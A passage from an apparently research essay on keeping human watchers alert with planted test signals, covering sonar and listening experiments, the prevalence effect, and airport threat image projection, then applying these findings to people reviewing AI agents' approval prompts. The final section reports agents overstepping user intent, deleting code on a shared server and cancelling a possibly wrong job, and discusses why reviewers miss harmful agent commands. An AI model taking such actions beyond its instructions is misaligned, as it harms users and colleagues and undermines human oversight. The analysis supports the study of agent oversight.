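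People also spent significantly more time looking at the search display when there were planted signals and feedback. This alone could produce much of the pattern in the results. In the earlier example, a watcher who ignored about 12 percent of items had a hit rate of 75 percent and a false alarm rate of 4.4 percent. If that watcher stops looking away, hits rise to 85 percent and false alarms to 5 percent. The calculated d' then rises from 2.38 to 2.68, and c falls from 0.52 to 0.30. The sonar researchers found the same combination of better discrimination, a lower threshold and slightly more false alarms. Planting signals may have improved people's judgment less than it gave them a reason to keep looking at the screen.

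The researchers also showed that the higher signal rate alone did not explain the benefit. This agrees with Wilkinson's finding that 40 extra signals an hour did little without feedback, and it is the best answer to Bergum and Lehr's objection that planting signals only raises the signal rate. Feedback is therefore the most likely source of most of the gain. With feedback, an operator who looks away and misses a planted signal is promptly told so.

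### Resemblance, feedback and number

The evidence is most consistent for making planted signals resemble real ones. Planted signals had no detectable effect on the real task when trainees could spot them without looking at the lamps. They helped somewhat when they required the same kind of judgment as real signals, as with Wilkinson's long tones, and helped most when they were identical. An organisation that cannot make perfect copies can still make signals that people will find only by examining the real material properly. Obvious fakes are a misleading measure, since high scores on them would hide poor detection of real signals.

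Feedback probably adds more than resemblance does, although the evidence for it is less consistent. The estimate of 43 points comes from one laboratory task with only eight real signals per session, so a single extra detection changed a person's score by 12.5 points. Prakash's weaker result is a reason not to expect such a large effect elsewhere. The sonar experiments support combining planted signals with feedback, but their main results do not show how much each contributed.

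The right number of planted signals is the least certain part. Planted signals outnumbered real ones by five to one in Wilkinson's experiment and by four to one in Prakash's, and neither study tried a different ratio. More planted signals mean more frequent feedback. In Wilkinson's experiment, feedback came every minute and a half on average, about as often as the scores that slowed the decline among students in Texas and Arizona. If frequent feedback keeps people attentive, one planted signal an hour may do little.

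However, the officers' visits at Fort Bliss were much less frequent and still had a large effect, perhaps because trainees were embarrassed to miss a signal in front of an officer. Missing a tone in Wilkinson's laboratory had no consequences for the listener. Far fewer planted signals might therefore be enough if people cared about missing them, but none of these experiments varied both the number of planted signals and the consequences of a miss.

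## How the share of bad items changes what a reviewer reports

Planting test signals raises prevalence, the share of items that are signals. Even when people aren't tired, they miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target in a simulated baggage-screening task. When the share of images with a target dropped from 50 to 1 percent, misses rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs found a wider gap in a game where players looked for 78 illegal items. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's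 *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Real signals can be about this rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) reports three or four cancers for every thousand women screened in North America.

The prevalence effect is a difference in detection between watches with common signals and watches with rare ones, while the vigilance decrement is a decline in detection during a watch. Either can occur without the other. In a 1961 experiment by W. P. Colquhoun, which Reece describes, people judged the brightness of 144 items over 40 minutes. They detected a larger share of the signals when there were 72 than when there were 12, but their detection declined over time only when there were 72.

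People have to learn how rare signals are, and this learning can cause part of the decline in detection during a watch. Colquhoun and Alan Baddeley gave people a short practice in which either 18 or 2 percent of items were signals, then a longer session at one of those two rates. People who had practised at the higher rate detected more signals in the session, and detection declined most when the rate had changed after practice. Learning the rate cannot be the only cause of the decline, because in a 1967 experiment by Simpson, people's threshold for reporting a signal rose during the watch even though more than half the items were signals.

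### The ideal threshold

Missing more signals when they are rare is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose a miss costs C_M, a false alarm costs C_F and correct responses cost nothing. An item gives the watcher an amount of evidence x. Signals give that amount with probability density S(x) and harmless items with density N(x). If p is the prevalence, reporting the item is the cheaper choice on average when

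p × S(x) × C_M > (1 − p) × N(x) × C_F

The left side is in proportion to the expected cost of staying silent, and the right side to the expected cost of reporting. Rearranging gives

S(x) / N(x) > β, where β = [(1 − p) / p] × (C_F / C_M)

The ratio on the left is called the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more likely this evidence is to come from a signal than from a harmless item. If both kinds of item vary equally and x is measured from the midpoint between their averages, the likelihood ratio is e raised to the power d' × x. Taking logarithms then gives the ideal decision threshold:

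c = ln(β) / d'

If one item in a thousand is a signal, a watcher with a d' of 2 who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad has a β of 999 and a c of 6.91 / 2 = 3.45. The average signal lies 1 standard deviation above the midpoint, so the watcher reports only signals at least 2.45 standard deviations above that average, which is fewer than 1 percent of them. If 3 percent of items are signals, c drops to 1.74, and the same watcher catches 23 percent of signals and wrongly reports 0.3 percent of harmless items.

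| Prevalence | Hits, equal costs | False alarms, equal costs | Hits, a miss costs 100 times as much | False alarms, a miss costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.0004% | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% | 84% | 16% |
| 3% | 23% | 0.3% | 94% | 33% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% | 99% | 58% |

When 0.1 percent of items are bad and a miss is as serious as a false alarm, the ideal watcher reports almost nothing, because even strong evidence is more likely to come from one of the many harmless items. Making a miss 100 times as serious has the same effect on the reporting threshold, β, as making bad items about 100 times as common.

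### How far people follow the ideal

People adjust in the direction the formula predicts, but not as far. In Reece's listening experiment, one group heard signals in 1.2 percent of items throughout each session, so the ideal β was about 82 if misses and false alarms mattered equally. Reece calculated the group's actual β for each quarter-hour over five days. It was below 82 in 29 of the 30 quarter-hours, and below 4 at the start of the first day.

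Wolfe's 2005 result also suggests that people adjust only partly to prevalence. If people had made as many false alarms as misses when half the images contained a target, their sensitivity (d') would have been 2.95. An ideal watcher with that sensitivity who treated misses and false alarms as equally bad would miss 53 percent of targets at 1 percent prevalence, but people missed only 30 percent. They may have underestimated how much prevalence should matter, or thought a miss was worse than a false alarm.

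Telling people the penalties for errors seems to affect them less reliably. Reece describes a 1971 experiment in which Williges varied both the prevalence of signals and the payoffs for each kind of response. Prevalence affected the threshold, but payoffs made no significant difference. In 1972 Guralnick raised the stakes for hits and misses from one point to ten, and people performed almost identically. Only the top scorer could win a $25 bonus, though, so most people had little reason to care about the points. In 1966 Levine had found that penalties did affect the threshold, but Levine had not told participants how common signals were. People may rely on penalties mainly when they know little about prevalence.

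*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest review of visual search experiments, confirms that prevalence mainly affects the threshold. It combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between searches at a target prevalence of 1 to 30 percent and searches at 40 to 60 percent. The average threshold was 1.8 standard deviations higher at the lower prevalence, while sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which was not significant. The difference in thresholds is so large that its direction is hardly in doubt, but its size may be exaggerated, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects and the review had usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

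A higher threshold for calling something a signal only partly explains why people miss rare targets. They may also give up sooner, before they have looked everywhere. In easy searches, some misses are slips by people used to pressing "no". Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that letting people correct their last response eliminates these slips but does not solve the problem in harder searches. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that people disengage from a search more often when they rarely find anything. All of these would lower the hit rate, so a low hit rate alone cannot show which is responsible.

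### How feedback can make the effect worse

Caruso and colleagues found a larger prevalence effect when people got feedback after every item, although feedback improves detection in many experiments. The shift in threshold was almost one standard deviation larger than when people got no feedback. Summaries after a block of items made no clear difference, but all the evidence on those came from one publication.

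In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) asked 51 people whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue. After 200 dots, the share from the blue half of the scale dropped from 50 to 10 percent. People who were getting feedback became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue, while people without feedback became more willing. Sensitivity hardly changed in either group. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice that they are saying "no" more often and compensate by saying "yes" to doubtful dots, while people with feedback notice that most of their errors are false alarms and say "yes" less often.

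Most people who watch for rare events do not learn the right answer after every item, so laboratory experiments with constant feedback may overstate the problem in workplaces. The finding also matters for how an organisation gives feedback, because constantly confirming that harmless items were harmless teaches people that signals are rare, while feedback on planted signals alone does not.

In 2012 Jeremy Schwark and colleagues falsely told people in a visual search experiment that some of their correct "no target" responses had been misses. Caruso and colleagues report that this made people readier to report a target and improved their detection of rare ones. In a simulated mammogram task, Melina Kunar and colleagues exaggerated people's misses in the summary after each block. This lowered people's thresholds for reporting so much that the usual prevalence effect reversed. An employer could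 hardly lie to its staff like this for long, but it can truthfully tell reviewers when they miss a planted signal.

### Bursts of frequent targets

In a 2007 experiment described by Chen and Howe, Wolfe and colleagues tried to keep people's thresholds low by inserting short bursts of frequent targets. People searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2 percent of which contained a weapon, without feedback. The researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images among these, half of which contained a weapon, and gave feedback on those blocks. People then missed no larger a share of the weapons in the 1,000 images than in the inserted blocks. They also raised more false alarms, and d' stayed about the same.

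The bursts added 40 percent to the number of images and contained 200 weapons, ten times as many as the ordinary images. Later research suggests that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images, so an organisation would have to keep inserting bursts. Two later studies, one with specialists who examine cells for cervical cancer and one with newly trained baggage screeners, again found that bursts lowered the threshold, but in both studies sensitivity also rose.

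Wolfe's team also tested whether showing any target often would help people find a rare one. Showing one kind of tool often helped people find a rarer tool, but showing a water bottle in 44 percent of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1 percent. Detection therefore seems to depend on how common that particular kind of signal is, which also fits the results from Mitroff and Biggs's game.

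Chen and Howe tested whether planted images could replace the second reader in breast screening. In their comparison condition, two people independently searched each image for a simulated tumour, and a reviewer settled disagreements. Four percent of the images contained a tumour. In the other condition, only one person searched each ordinary image, which left time for planted images that always contained a tumour. These raised the overall prevalence to 44 percent, with about 18 planted tumours for every one in an ordinary image. The researchers told people about the planted images in advance and gave feedback only on those.

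In an experiment with the letter T as the target, planting probably raised both hits and false alarms, and there was weak evidence of higher sensitivity. In another experiment, the targets were blurred discs that looked more like tumours. False alarms almost tripled with planting, to about 20 percent, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Only 14 students did the initial searching in each experiment, and the conditions differed in the number of readers and in how reviewers checked reports, so the results do not isolate the effect of planting. But they suggest that planting can lower people's threshold for reporting a target even when they know about it.

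### Looking in the right places

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. In its first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls in 250 displays, and 10 percent of the displays contained a T. In some blocks the researchers added 50 displays with feedback. These came either in a single burst halfway through, with a T in half of them, or scattered throughout, with a T in all of them. Both methods improved detection of Ts in the other displays by similar amounts, and false alarms stayed below about 2 percent.

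Next, 160 students looked for both Ts and Os. The more often the planted targets were one letter, the more students improved at finding that letter. When every planted target was a T, students got no better at finding Os, and vice versa. This is a serious limitation for any organisation that faces many kinds of threat, because it might have to plant all of them often.

In an eye-tracking study of another 32 students, overall detection rose from 68 to 76 percent with planted targets. The share of targets that students never looked at fell from 18 to 12.5 percent, but the share they looked at and failed to recognise showed no clear change. The students also looked first at shapes resembling the target that the researchers planted most often. So planting seems to have directed their search without changing how much evidence they needed to recognise a target once they looked at it.

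In a final experiment with 81 students, planting targets raised detection of the more frequently planted target from 70.5 to 78.9 percent. Students who got feedback did better overall, but the benefit of planting did not depend significantly on feedback. The 8.4-point gain is close to the 7 points that planting without feedback added in Wilkinson's experiment with tones, but much smaller than the gain in that experiment when feedback accompanied identical tones.

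Becker and colleagues could not calculate d' because false alarms were so rare. If false alarms began at 1 percent, a threshold change large enough to explain the average gain in the last experiment would have added less than one false alarm per student. The eye movements are therefore better evidence than the false alarm rates against a pure change in threshold.

These results are compatible with Chen and Howe's. A T is easy to recognise once someone looks straight at it, so anything that makes people look for Ts will help them find more with few extra false alarms. A blurred disc stays ambiguous no matter how long someone looks at it, and people who expect more tumours will call more of these discs tumours. Planting should therefore cause fewer false alarms where people miss signals by overlooking them than where they see them and misjudge them. The sonar operators who spent more time looking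 at their displays when there were planted signals probably overlooked fewer signals and also misjudged fewer of those they saw.

### Raising prevalence during a watch

In Reece's listening experiment, increasing the number of signals during each session slowed the rise in the threshold for reporting a signal but did not stop it. On the third day, β, the measure of that threshold, rose from 7.3 to 15.6 in a group that heard four signals every quarter-hour. It rose from 12.5 to 16.4 in a group whose signals increased from four to ten per quarter-hour, though an ideal watcher would have cut β by more than half. Each group had only four students, and the values were erratic. Starting with signals in 2.1 percent of items instead of 1.2 percent made no clear difference to detection.

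A more recent experiment compared different signal rates instead of raising the rate during a watch. Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025), in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, had 56 people watch a stream of images, most lasting 0.8 seconds, and respond to any that lasted 1.2 seconds. Each person did the task at signal rates of 10, 15 and 20 percent. Detection and sensitivity (d') declined over time and the threshold for responding rose, and the researchers concluded that the decline persists despite modest changes in prevalence. Sensitivity was somewhat higher when signals were more common.

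However, the experiment covered a narrow range of signal rates. Going from 10 to 20 percent lowers the logarithm of the ideal β by 0.8, while going from 0.1 to 3 percent lowers it by 3.4. Planting test signals where real ones are very rare could therefore have a much larger effect on the threshold than this experiment could show. It would probably do more to raise detection throughout the watch than to flatten the decline.

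### When more false alarms are worth it

Planting changes neither how common real signals are nor what errors cost, so it does not change the ideal threshold. A lower threshold is useful only if watchers were reporting too little to begin with. Suppose planting raises hits on real signals by ΔH and false alarms by ΔF. Leaving aside the time spent on planted signals, the change is worth making if

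C_M / C_F > [(1 − p) / p] × (ΔF / ΔH)

In the earlier example, the watcher's threshold had risen. When 1 percent of items were signals, returning to the original threshold added about 27 false alarms for each extra signal caught. At a real prevalence of 0.1 percent, it would add about 276. Among 100,000 items, the watcher would catch 10 more signals but raise almost 2,800 more false alarms, too many for an organisation that can investigate only a few hundred reports.

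Planting test signals is more worthwhile when people can dismiss false alarms quickly, as the sonar operators could. Before planting any, an organisation should estimate how much harm misses and false alarms do, because a higher hit rate can look like a success even when the extra false alarms do more harm than the extra hits prevent.

Where possible, improving sensitivity is better than lowering the threshold. The ideal watcher described earlier, with a d' of 2 and equal costs, would catch about 1 of 100 real signals among 100,000 items. If planting made this watcher act as though 3 percent of items were signals, it would catch about 23, with about 310 false alarms. If clearer displays or better training raised d' to 3 instead, it would catch 21, with only 7 false alarms.

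## Threat image projection in airport baggage screening

Planted signals became part of everyday work in baggage screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to a 1964 remark by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Many countries now require airports to use threat image projection (TIP), both to keep screeners alert and to measure how well they detect prohibited items. Researchers have tested the measurement thoroughly, but there is hardly any direct evidence that TIP helps screeners find more real weapons.

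### One planted image from start to finish

To add a gun to the X-ray image of a passenger's rucksack, the software picks an image of a gun at random from a prerecorded X-ray library and merges it with the rucksack image at a random position. The gun looks real only if its color and brightness fit its own material and whatever lies above or below it.

If the screener presses a button to report something suspicious, a message immediately confirms that the gun was planted. The screener then has to examine the rucksack again without the gun, because it may also contain a real weapon. If the screener passes the rucksack or takes too long, a message appears alongside the gun to show what the screener missed. Either way, the software stores the result under the screener's personal login.

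When a screener presses the button for a bag in which the software has planted nothing, the software displays a message to that effect, and staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. Screeners get no message when they correctly pass an ordinary bag, so TIP avoids the constant feedback that worsens the prevalence effect in laboratory experiments.

### Projected items and prepared bags

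Screeners who check hold baggage usually cannot see the bags themselves, so the software can show them a complete X-ray image of a different bag with a weapon inside. This would not work at a passenger checkpoint, where the screener can see the bags on the belt and would notice the mismatch.

Prepared bag images make a better test than projected items because staff can check each image beforehand and discard any that seem odd, and every screener who gets a particular image faces the same difficulty. The same projected knife may land on an empty tray for one screener and behind a laptop for another.

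Prepared bags can also be harmless, and the share of these that a screener rejects is the false alarm rate. At a passenger checkpoint, a screener who rejects an ordinary bag may have made a mistake, but may also have spotted a real weapon, a large bottle of liquid or a laptop that the passenger should have taken out. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that the software records all these rejections in the same way. Among the 333 cabin baggage screeners in their data, the rejection rate for ordinary bags ranged from 0 to 19 percent.

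Without data on false alarms, an airport cannot tell a screener with high sensitivity from one who readily reports bags as suspicious. An airport using TIP records from a passenger checkpoint could therefore rank one screener well above another who is equally good at telling weapons from harmless items.

### Rates, libraries and rules

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues put the usual rate of planted items at 1 to 4 percent of bags. At the European airport they studied, the software planted an item in 2.9 percent of bags. The average screener received 345 planted items in half a year, or roughly three per working day. By comparison, Wilkinson's listeners, whose detection improved so much in the laboratory, heard 40 planted tones an hour.

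The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 23/2008* (2008) called for minimum and maximum rates, and for airports to expand and update their image libraries so that screeners do not learn to recognize the images. The Commission kept the technical requirements secret because they could help someone get a weapon past a checkpoint.

Some later rules are public. They appear in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), here in the version retained in UK law:

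- The screener must get no sign that an image is planted until the feedback message appears.
- A screener should not see the same prepared bag twice within 12 months.
- Employers must evaluate each screener every six months and share the result with them.
- TIP can replace the usual six hours of image training every six months only if the library has at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different articles, and the screener spends at least a third of their working hours on the equipment.

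The airport in the study had two types of X-ray machine, each with its own library of about 1,000 images. Each library showed some 250 items from four angles, and bombs made up about 60 percent of the images. The airport replaced at least 10 percent of the images a year. A screener who stayed for all four years would have seen planted items about 2,760 times on average. At the minimum replacement rate, and if the two libraries shared no items, they would have contained 650 to 700 different items over that time, so the screener would have seen each one about four times on average. Some screeners may therefore have learned to recognize some of the items.

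### How many planted images it takes to score a screener

Chance affects any screener's hit rate, because one person may happen to get easier images than another. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If T is the variance of screeners' true hit rates and E is the random variance of a single result, the reliability of a score based on n planted images is

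r = T / (T + E/n)

More images shrink the random part and leave the real differences unchanged. With k times as many images, a reliability of r₁ becomes

r₂ = k × r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists published in 1910 and have since used to decide how long a test should be. It might have failed for TIP, because screeners see different images and their ability can change over the months of testing.

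Buser and colleagues checked the formula with 1,199,838 planted items that 728 screeners saw between July 2015 and June 2019. They put each screener's results in chronological order, paired neighboring ones, and split each pair at random between two halves. They then correlated the screeners' hit rates in the two halves. After 10,000 such splits for each number of images, the average correlations closely followed the formula. The table shows how many planted images a screener needed for different levels of reliability.

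| Half-year | Images for 0.7 | Images for 0.8 | Images for 0.9 | Screeners with too few images for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93 | 159 | 357 | 25% |
| Fifth | 112 | 191 | 429 | 21% |
| Eighth | 189 | 324 | 728 | 82% |

At first, about 100 images were enough for a reliability of 0.7, but the number needed had nearly doubled by the end because screeners had become harder to tell apart. The average hit rate stayed below 90 percent for the first five half-years and then approached the maximum. In a hypothetical example, the average rises from 85 to 92 percent while the standard deviation of screeners' true hit rates narrows from 5.7 to 3 points. The random variance of a single result falls by about 40 percent, but the variance between screeners falls by more than 70 percent. The number of images needed therefore rises from about 90 to about 190, similar to the increase at the airport.

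Screeners may have improved through experience, training or better recruitment, or they may have learned to recognize the images. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace more of the easy images once the average hit rate nears 90 percent, which would restore the differences between screeners' hit rates in either case.

A reliability of 0.7 is enough to compare groups, for instance to test whether a new machine helps. For decisions about individuals, the usual advice is at least 0.8 and preferably 0.9. Yet the European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate is too low, and some airports reward or penalize screeners for their scores. If the pass mark were 80 percent on 100 planted images, a screener whose true hit rate is 85 percent would fail about one time in fifteen. One whose true rate is 78 percent would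 pass more than one time in three.

An airport could collect results for a full year or plant more images. Waiting requires nothing extra but delays help for weak screeners. The ceiling matters less if the airport only wants to know whether someone meets a fixed standard, because the random error in each score also shrank over the four years.

Hofer and Schwaninger had found much lower reliability for projected items. Among their 333 cabin baggage screeners, hit rates on odd and even days correlated at only 0.19 over one month and 0.33 over seven. They also studied 74 hold baggage screeners, who saw prepared bags. The library combined each of 64 bombs, chosen by police experts, with eight bags of different difficulty. For this group, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

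This is weaker evidence for prepared bags than it looks, because the two groups also differed in other ways. The cabin screeners had spent several weeks with the same library before the study and detected nearly everything, while the hold screeners practiced on different images and then faced a harder set. The later study found acceptable reliability with projected items, so the cabin screeners' very high hit rates probably explain much of the difference.

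### Planted images compared with smuggled items

A reliable score could still measure the wrong skill, such as recognizing fakes. Airports can check this with covert tests, in which someone carries a real prohibited item through the checkpoint unannounced. Buser and colleagues compared TIP records with 1,184 covert tests of about 470 screeners at the X-ray machines. The screeners detected 79 percent of the smuggled items.

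Screeners who detected more planted images also did better on the covert tests. Each standard deviation increase in TIP hit rate was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of detecting the smuggled item. If the average screener detects 79 percent of smuggled items, a screener one standard deviation above average would detect about 85 percent, and one standard deviation below, about 72 percent. The comparison adjusted for the type of item, checkpoint, machine and test difficulty.

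It is safer to say that the two scores are correlated than that TIP predicts failure on a covert test, although the researchers describe the result as prediction. They used planted images from the six months after each covert test as well as the six months before. Staff also discussed each result with the screener, which could have changed how that person worked afterwards.

Earlier evidence on whether TIP results correlate with covert test results was mixed. In *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018) tested American screeners on 72 simulated bags on a tablet and found that high scorers were also faster and more accurate at work. Buser and colleagues report that the same research found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP and covert tests in one set of data and none in another. According to a 2017 poster by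 the three researchers, Mitroff and Sharpe co-own a company that assesses screeners, but this is more relevant to their claims for the tablet test than to the mixed result on TIP.

The two studies are compatible. An odds ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16 with the result of a single covert test, because luck plays a large part in whether someone finds one particular item. A small set of tests could easily miss a correlation this weak. The four-year study is the better evidence, although it covers only one airport.

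Covert tests are more realistic than TIP but happen far too rarely to rank individual screeners. The screeners in the four-year study had about 2.5 covert tests each. If a covert test separated good screeners from poor ones as well as a planted image did in the first half-year, a score based on 2.5 tests would have a reliability of 0.06.

The screeners detected a larger share of planted images than of smuggled items, so an airport should not expect someone with a TIP hit rate of 90 percent to catch 90 percent of real weapons. The 79 percent figure is not the true rate for real weapons either, because it depends on how hard the testers make their tests. The odds of detection in the hardest tests were only about an eighth of those in the easiest. *Covert Testing*, a US Transportation Security Administration page archived in 2009, describes testers devising harder methods whenever officers learn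 to catch the old ones. If the tests keep getting harder, the detection rate could fall without screeners getting worse.

### Images that look wrong

Some planted images are easy to recognize as fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger studied this in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022). They first interviewed nine screeners. Five described items in impossible positions, and none had noticed a noise or delay that gave an image away. Another 51 screeners then rated 600 planted images from their own airport.

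The researchers chose extra images that screeners had missed. After correcting for this, they found that 24 percent of images contained visible artifacts, such as an item that appeared to pass through the heel of a shoe or lie at an angle when everything around it was flat. In 26 percent, the scenario was unrealistic, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where nobody would try to hide it. Altogether, 34 percent had at least one of these faults.

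The faults were more common when the software projected an item onto loose belongings in a tray (65 percent) than into a bag or suitcase (8 percent). An airport could therefore avoid most of these faults by planting more items in bags. It would still need to plant some in trays, or screeners might learn to pay less attention to trays.

Fake threat images can harm security if screeners start looking for artifacts instead of weapons, and they can also inflate hit rates. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, measured this inflation by giving the same 600 images to 83 other screeners in a simulated task, mixed with many bags that contained no threat. Items at odd angles were easier to find, probably because they attract attention before screeners recognize them. Items that seemed to pass through other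 objects were no easier to find, perhaps because screeners notice this fault only after spotting the item.

The researchers estimated that an odd angle lowered the miss rate by 6.5 percentage points. Only about one image in six had this fault, so removing it would raise the airport's overall miss rate from 11.7 to 12.8 percent. Leaving out simple bags had a much larger effect, lowering the detection rate by about 10 points. TIP scores therefore seem too high mainly because the software often puts weapons in simple bags, where they are easy to see, while a terrorist would probably choose a more cluttered one.

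Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that screeners cannot be relying on odd angles, because they would then detect only one planted item in six, and the airport's records show that they detect 88 percent. This shows only that screeners do not rely on odd angles alone. They could still use odd angles as a shortcut when available, and they may notice other artifacts that they cannot describe. But the link between TIP results and covert test results would be hard to explain if TIP mostly measured skill at spotting fakes.

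Automatic screening could give screeners a new clue that a bag contains a planted item. The European rules allow software to clear simple bags without showing them to a screener, but forbid it to clear any bag with a planted item. If the software normally cleared every simple bag, a screener who saw one might suspect that it contained a planted item.

### When no planted item was present

TIP can also give screeners false reassurance. Buser and colleagues repeat a warning from Schwaninger that screeners who have only ever seen planted weapons may assume a bag is safe when the system tells them it planted nothing. That message should instead make them more suspicious.

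Suppose a screener checks 100,000 bags and reports every object that looks like a gun: 400 planted guns, one real gun and 20 harmless objects. Before the message appears, the chance that a reported object is a real gun is 1 in 421. If the message rules out a planted gun, the chance rises to 1 in 21. But a screener may work for years without seeing a real gun, and during that time will learn that a gun on the screen is almost always a test.

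Staff can guard against this mistake by thoroughly searching every bag that a screener reports. Frequent covert tests also help, because they give screeners experience of reporting an item that turns out to be real. They also cover hand searches and pat-downs, which TIP cannot test. For these reasons, Buser and colleagues say that TIP should not replace covert tests.

### Does TIP help screeners find more real weapons?

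Officials have long said that TIP improves screeners' work. US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). TSA's *Threat Image Projection*, a page archived in 2009, says the agency projects threats so that officers "remain focused and attentive". The European regulation of 2008 says airports should use TIP to improve screeners' performance. These statements describe TIP's purpose, and none cites a test of its effect.

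Fobes and McAnulty (1995) wrote one FAA test plan, *Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System (SPEARS)*, and another covered checked baggage. But there appears to be no published controlled trial comparing how often screeners find real or smuggled weapons with TIP on and with it off.

Old test results cannot fill the gap. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2001), American screeners missed 13 percent of the FAA's test objects in 1978 and 20 percent in 1987, but the FAA has kept the results secret since 1997. The European screeners, who had TIP, missed 21 percent of smuggled items. The similarity means little because the items and testing methods differed. Comparing American airports by their TIP records would also be difficult, since some did not report them. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, charts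 the share of airports with missing TIP data from 2009 to 2014.

Screeners who are good at finding planted TIP items are also good at finding items smuggled in covert tests. This does not show that TIP improves detection either, because all of these screeners worked with TIP and might have done just as well without it. The rise in hit rates over four years is also inconclusive, because it could have come from screeners growing familiar with the images.

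Laboratory research makes a benefit plausible. Planted signals with feedback helped sonar operators find targets sooner, and bursts of frequent targets improved detection among newly trained baggage screeners. But this research used many more targets than a few planted items a day. TIP also does not always prevent the decline. Meuter and Lacherez found one in TIP records when bags came quickly.

The mix of planted items may also matter. In the experiments by Becker and colleagues, planting one kind of target did not help people find another. If the software chose images evenly from the newer of the European airport's two libraries, bombs would appear in about 1.9 percent of bags and guns in about 0.4 percent. Yet screeners in the covert tests found bombs and guns about equally often, after allowing for the difficulty of the test. Bombs may be harder to recognize, which could hide a benefit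 from seeing them more often.

A trial could settle the question by randomly switching TIP on and off across checkpoints and weeks, then comparing covert test results. Detecting a rise from 79 to 84 percent would take about 940 tests in each group, for the usual 80 percent chance of a significant result. At the European airport's pace of 1,184 tests in four years, that would take more than six years. Detecting a rise to 89 percent would take only about 210 tests in each group, or less than a year and a half. A single airport's testing program could therefore detect a large benefit, but detecting a modest one would require several airports to work together.

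Airports could get a partial answer from records they already have. Because the software plants items at random, some screeners will have seen one in the last few minutes, while others will have gone an hour without. If a recent planted item makes screeners more alert, they should be more likely to catch the next one. With more than a million results, researchers could detect even a small effect, though only on how often screeners catch planted items. They could make the same comparison for covert tests, but would need many more of those tests to detect anything but a large effect.

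## The evidence closest to agent review: simulated phishing and approval prompts

Unlike baggage screeners, people who review AI agents often don't know even roughly what they are looking for and have other work to do while they look. In manual mode, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code pauses before an action and shows an approval prompt, which the user accepts or refuses. The prompts interrupt the user's other work, and most concern routine steps such as running a test. Occasionally, the proposed action would delete the wrong files or send a password to an outside server.

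Whether an agent's action is harmful can depend on what the user asked for, whereas a gun in a cabin bag is prohibited whatever the passenger intended. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives examples from the company's incident record. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete versions of the code on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's. Either action would have been fine under slightly different instructions.

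The prompt may also show too little. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. An alert reviewer who doesn't open the file would miss a harmful script as easily as a tired reviewer would.

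| | Radar | Baggage screening | Approval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other work during the watch | None | None | Usually the reviewer's own project |
| What sets the pace | The display | Partly the queue | The reviewer, since the agent waits |
| What counts as a signal | One kind of mark | Many kinds of object | Often depends on earlier instructions |
| How a watcher misses one | By doing nothing | By passing the bag | By pressing "approve" |
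| Can the watcher switch the checks off? | No | No | Often |

The last row matters a great deal in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

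The effect of rarity is the finding most likely to carry over to agent review, since in almost any task people learn how often they need to object. The consequences for reviewers also discourage refusals. Refusing a harmless action delays their own work at once, while the damage from approving a harmful one may come later or fall on colleagues. Under the formula for the ideal threshold, a reviewer who gives more weight to the immediate delay will refuse less often than the employer would want, even when fully alert.

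How reviewers' detection changes over a session is less certain. A prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it, so reviewers can set their own pace, like the English mammogram readers whose detection held up for two hours. Unlike those readers, though, they are trying to finish something else. Approving is also a habitual key press, so errors may come from haste, as they probably did in the experiment with cities and mountains. Something that makes reviewers stop and read may therefore help them more than a rest would.

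### Planted emails

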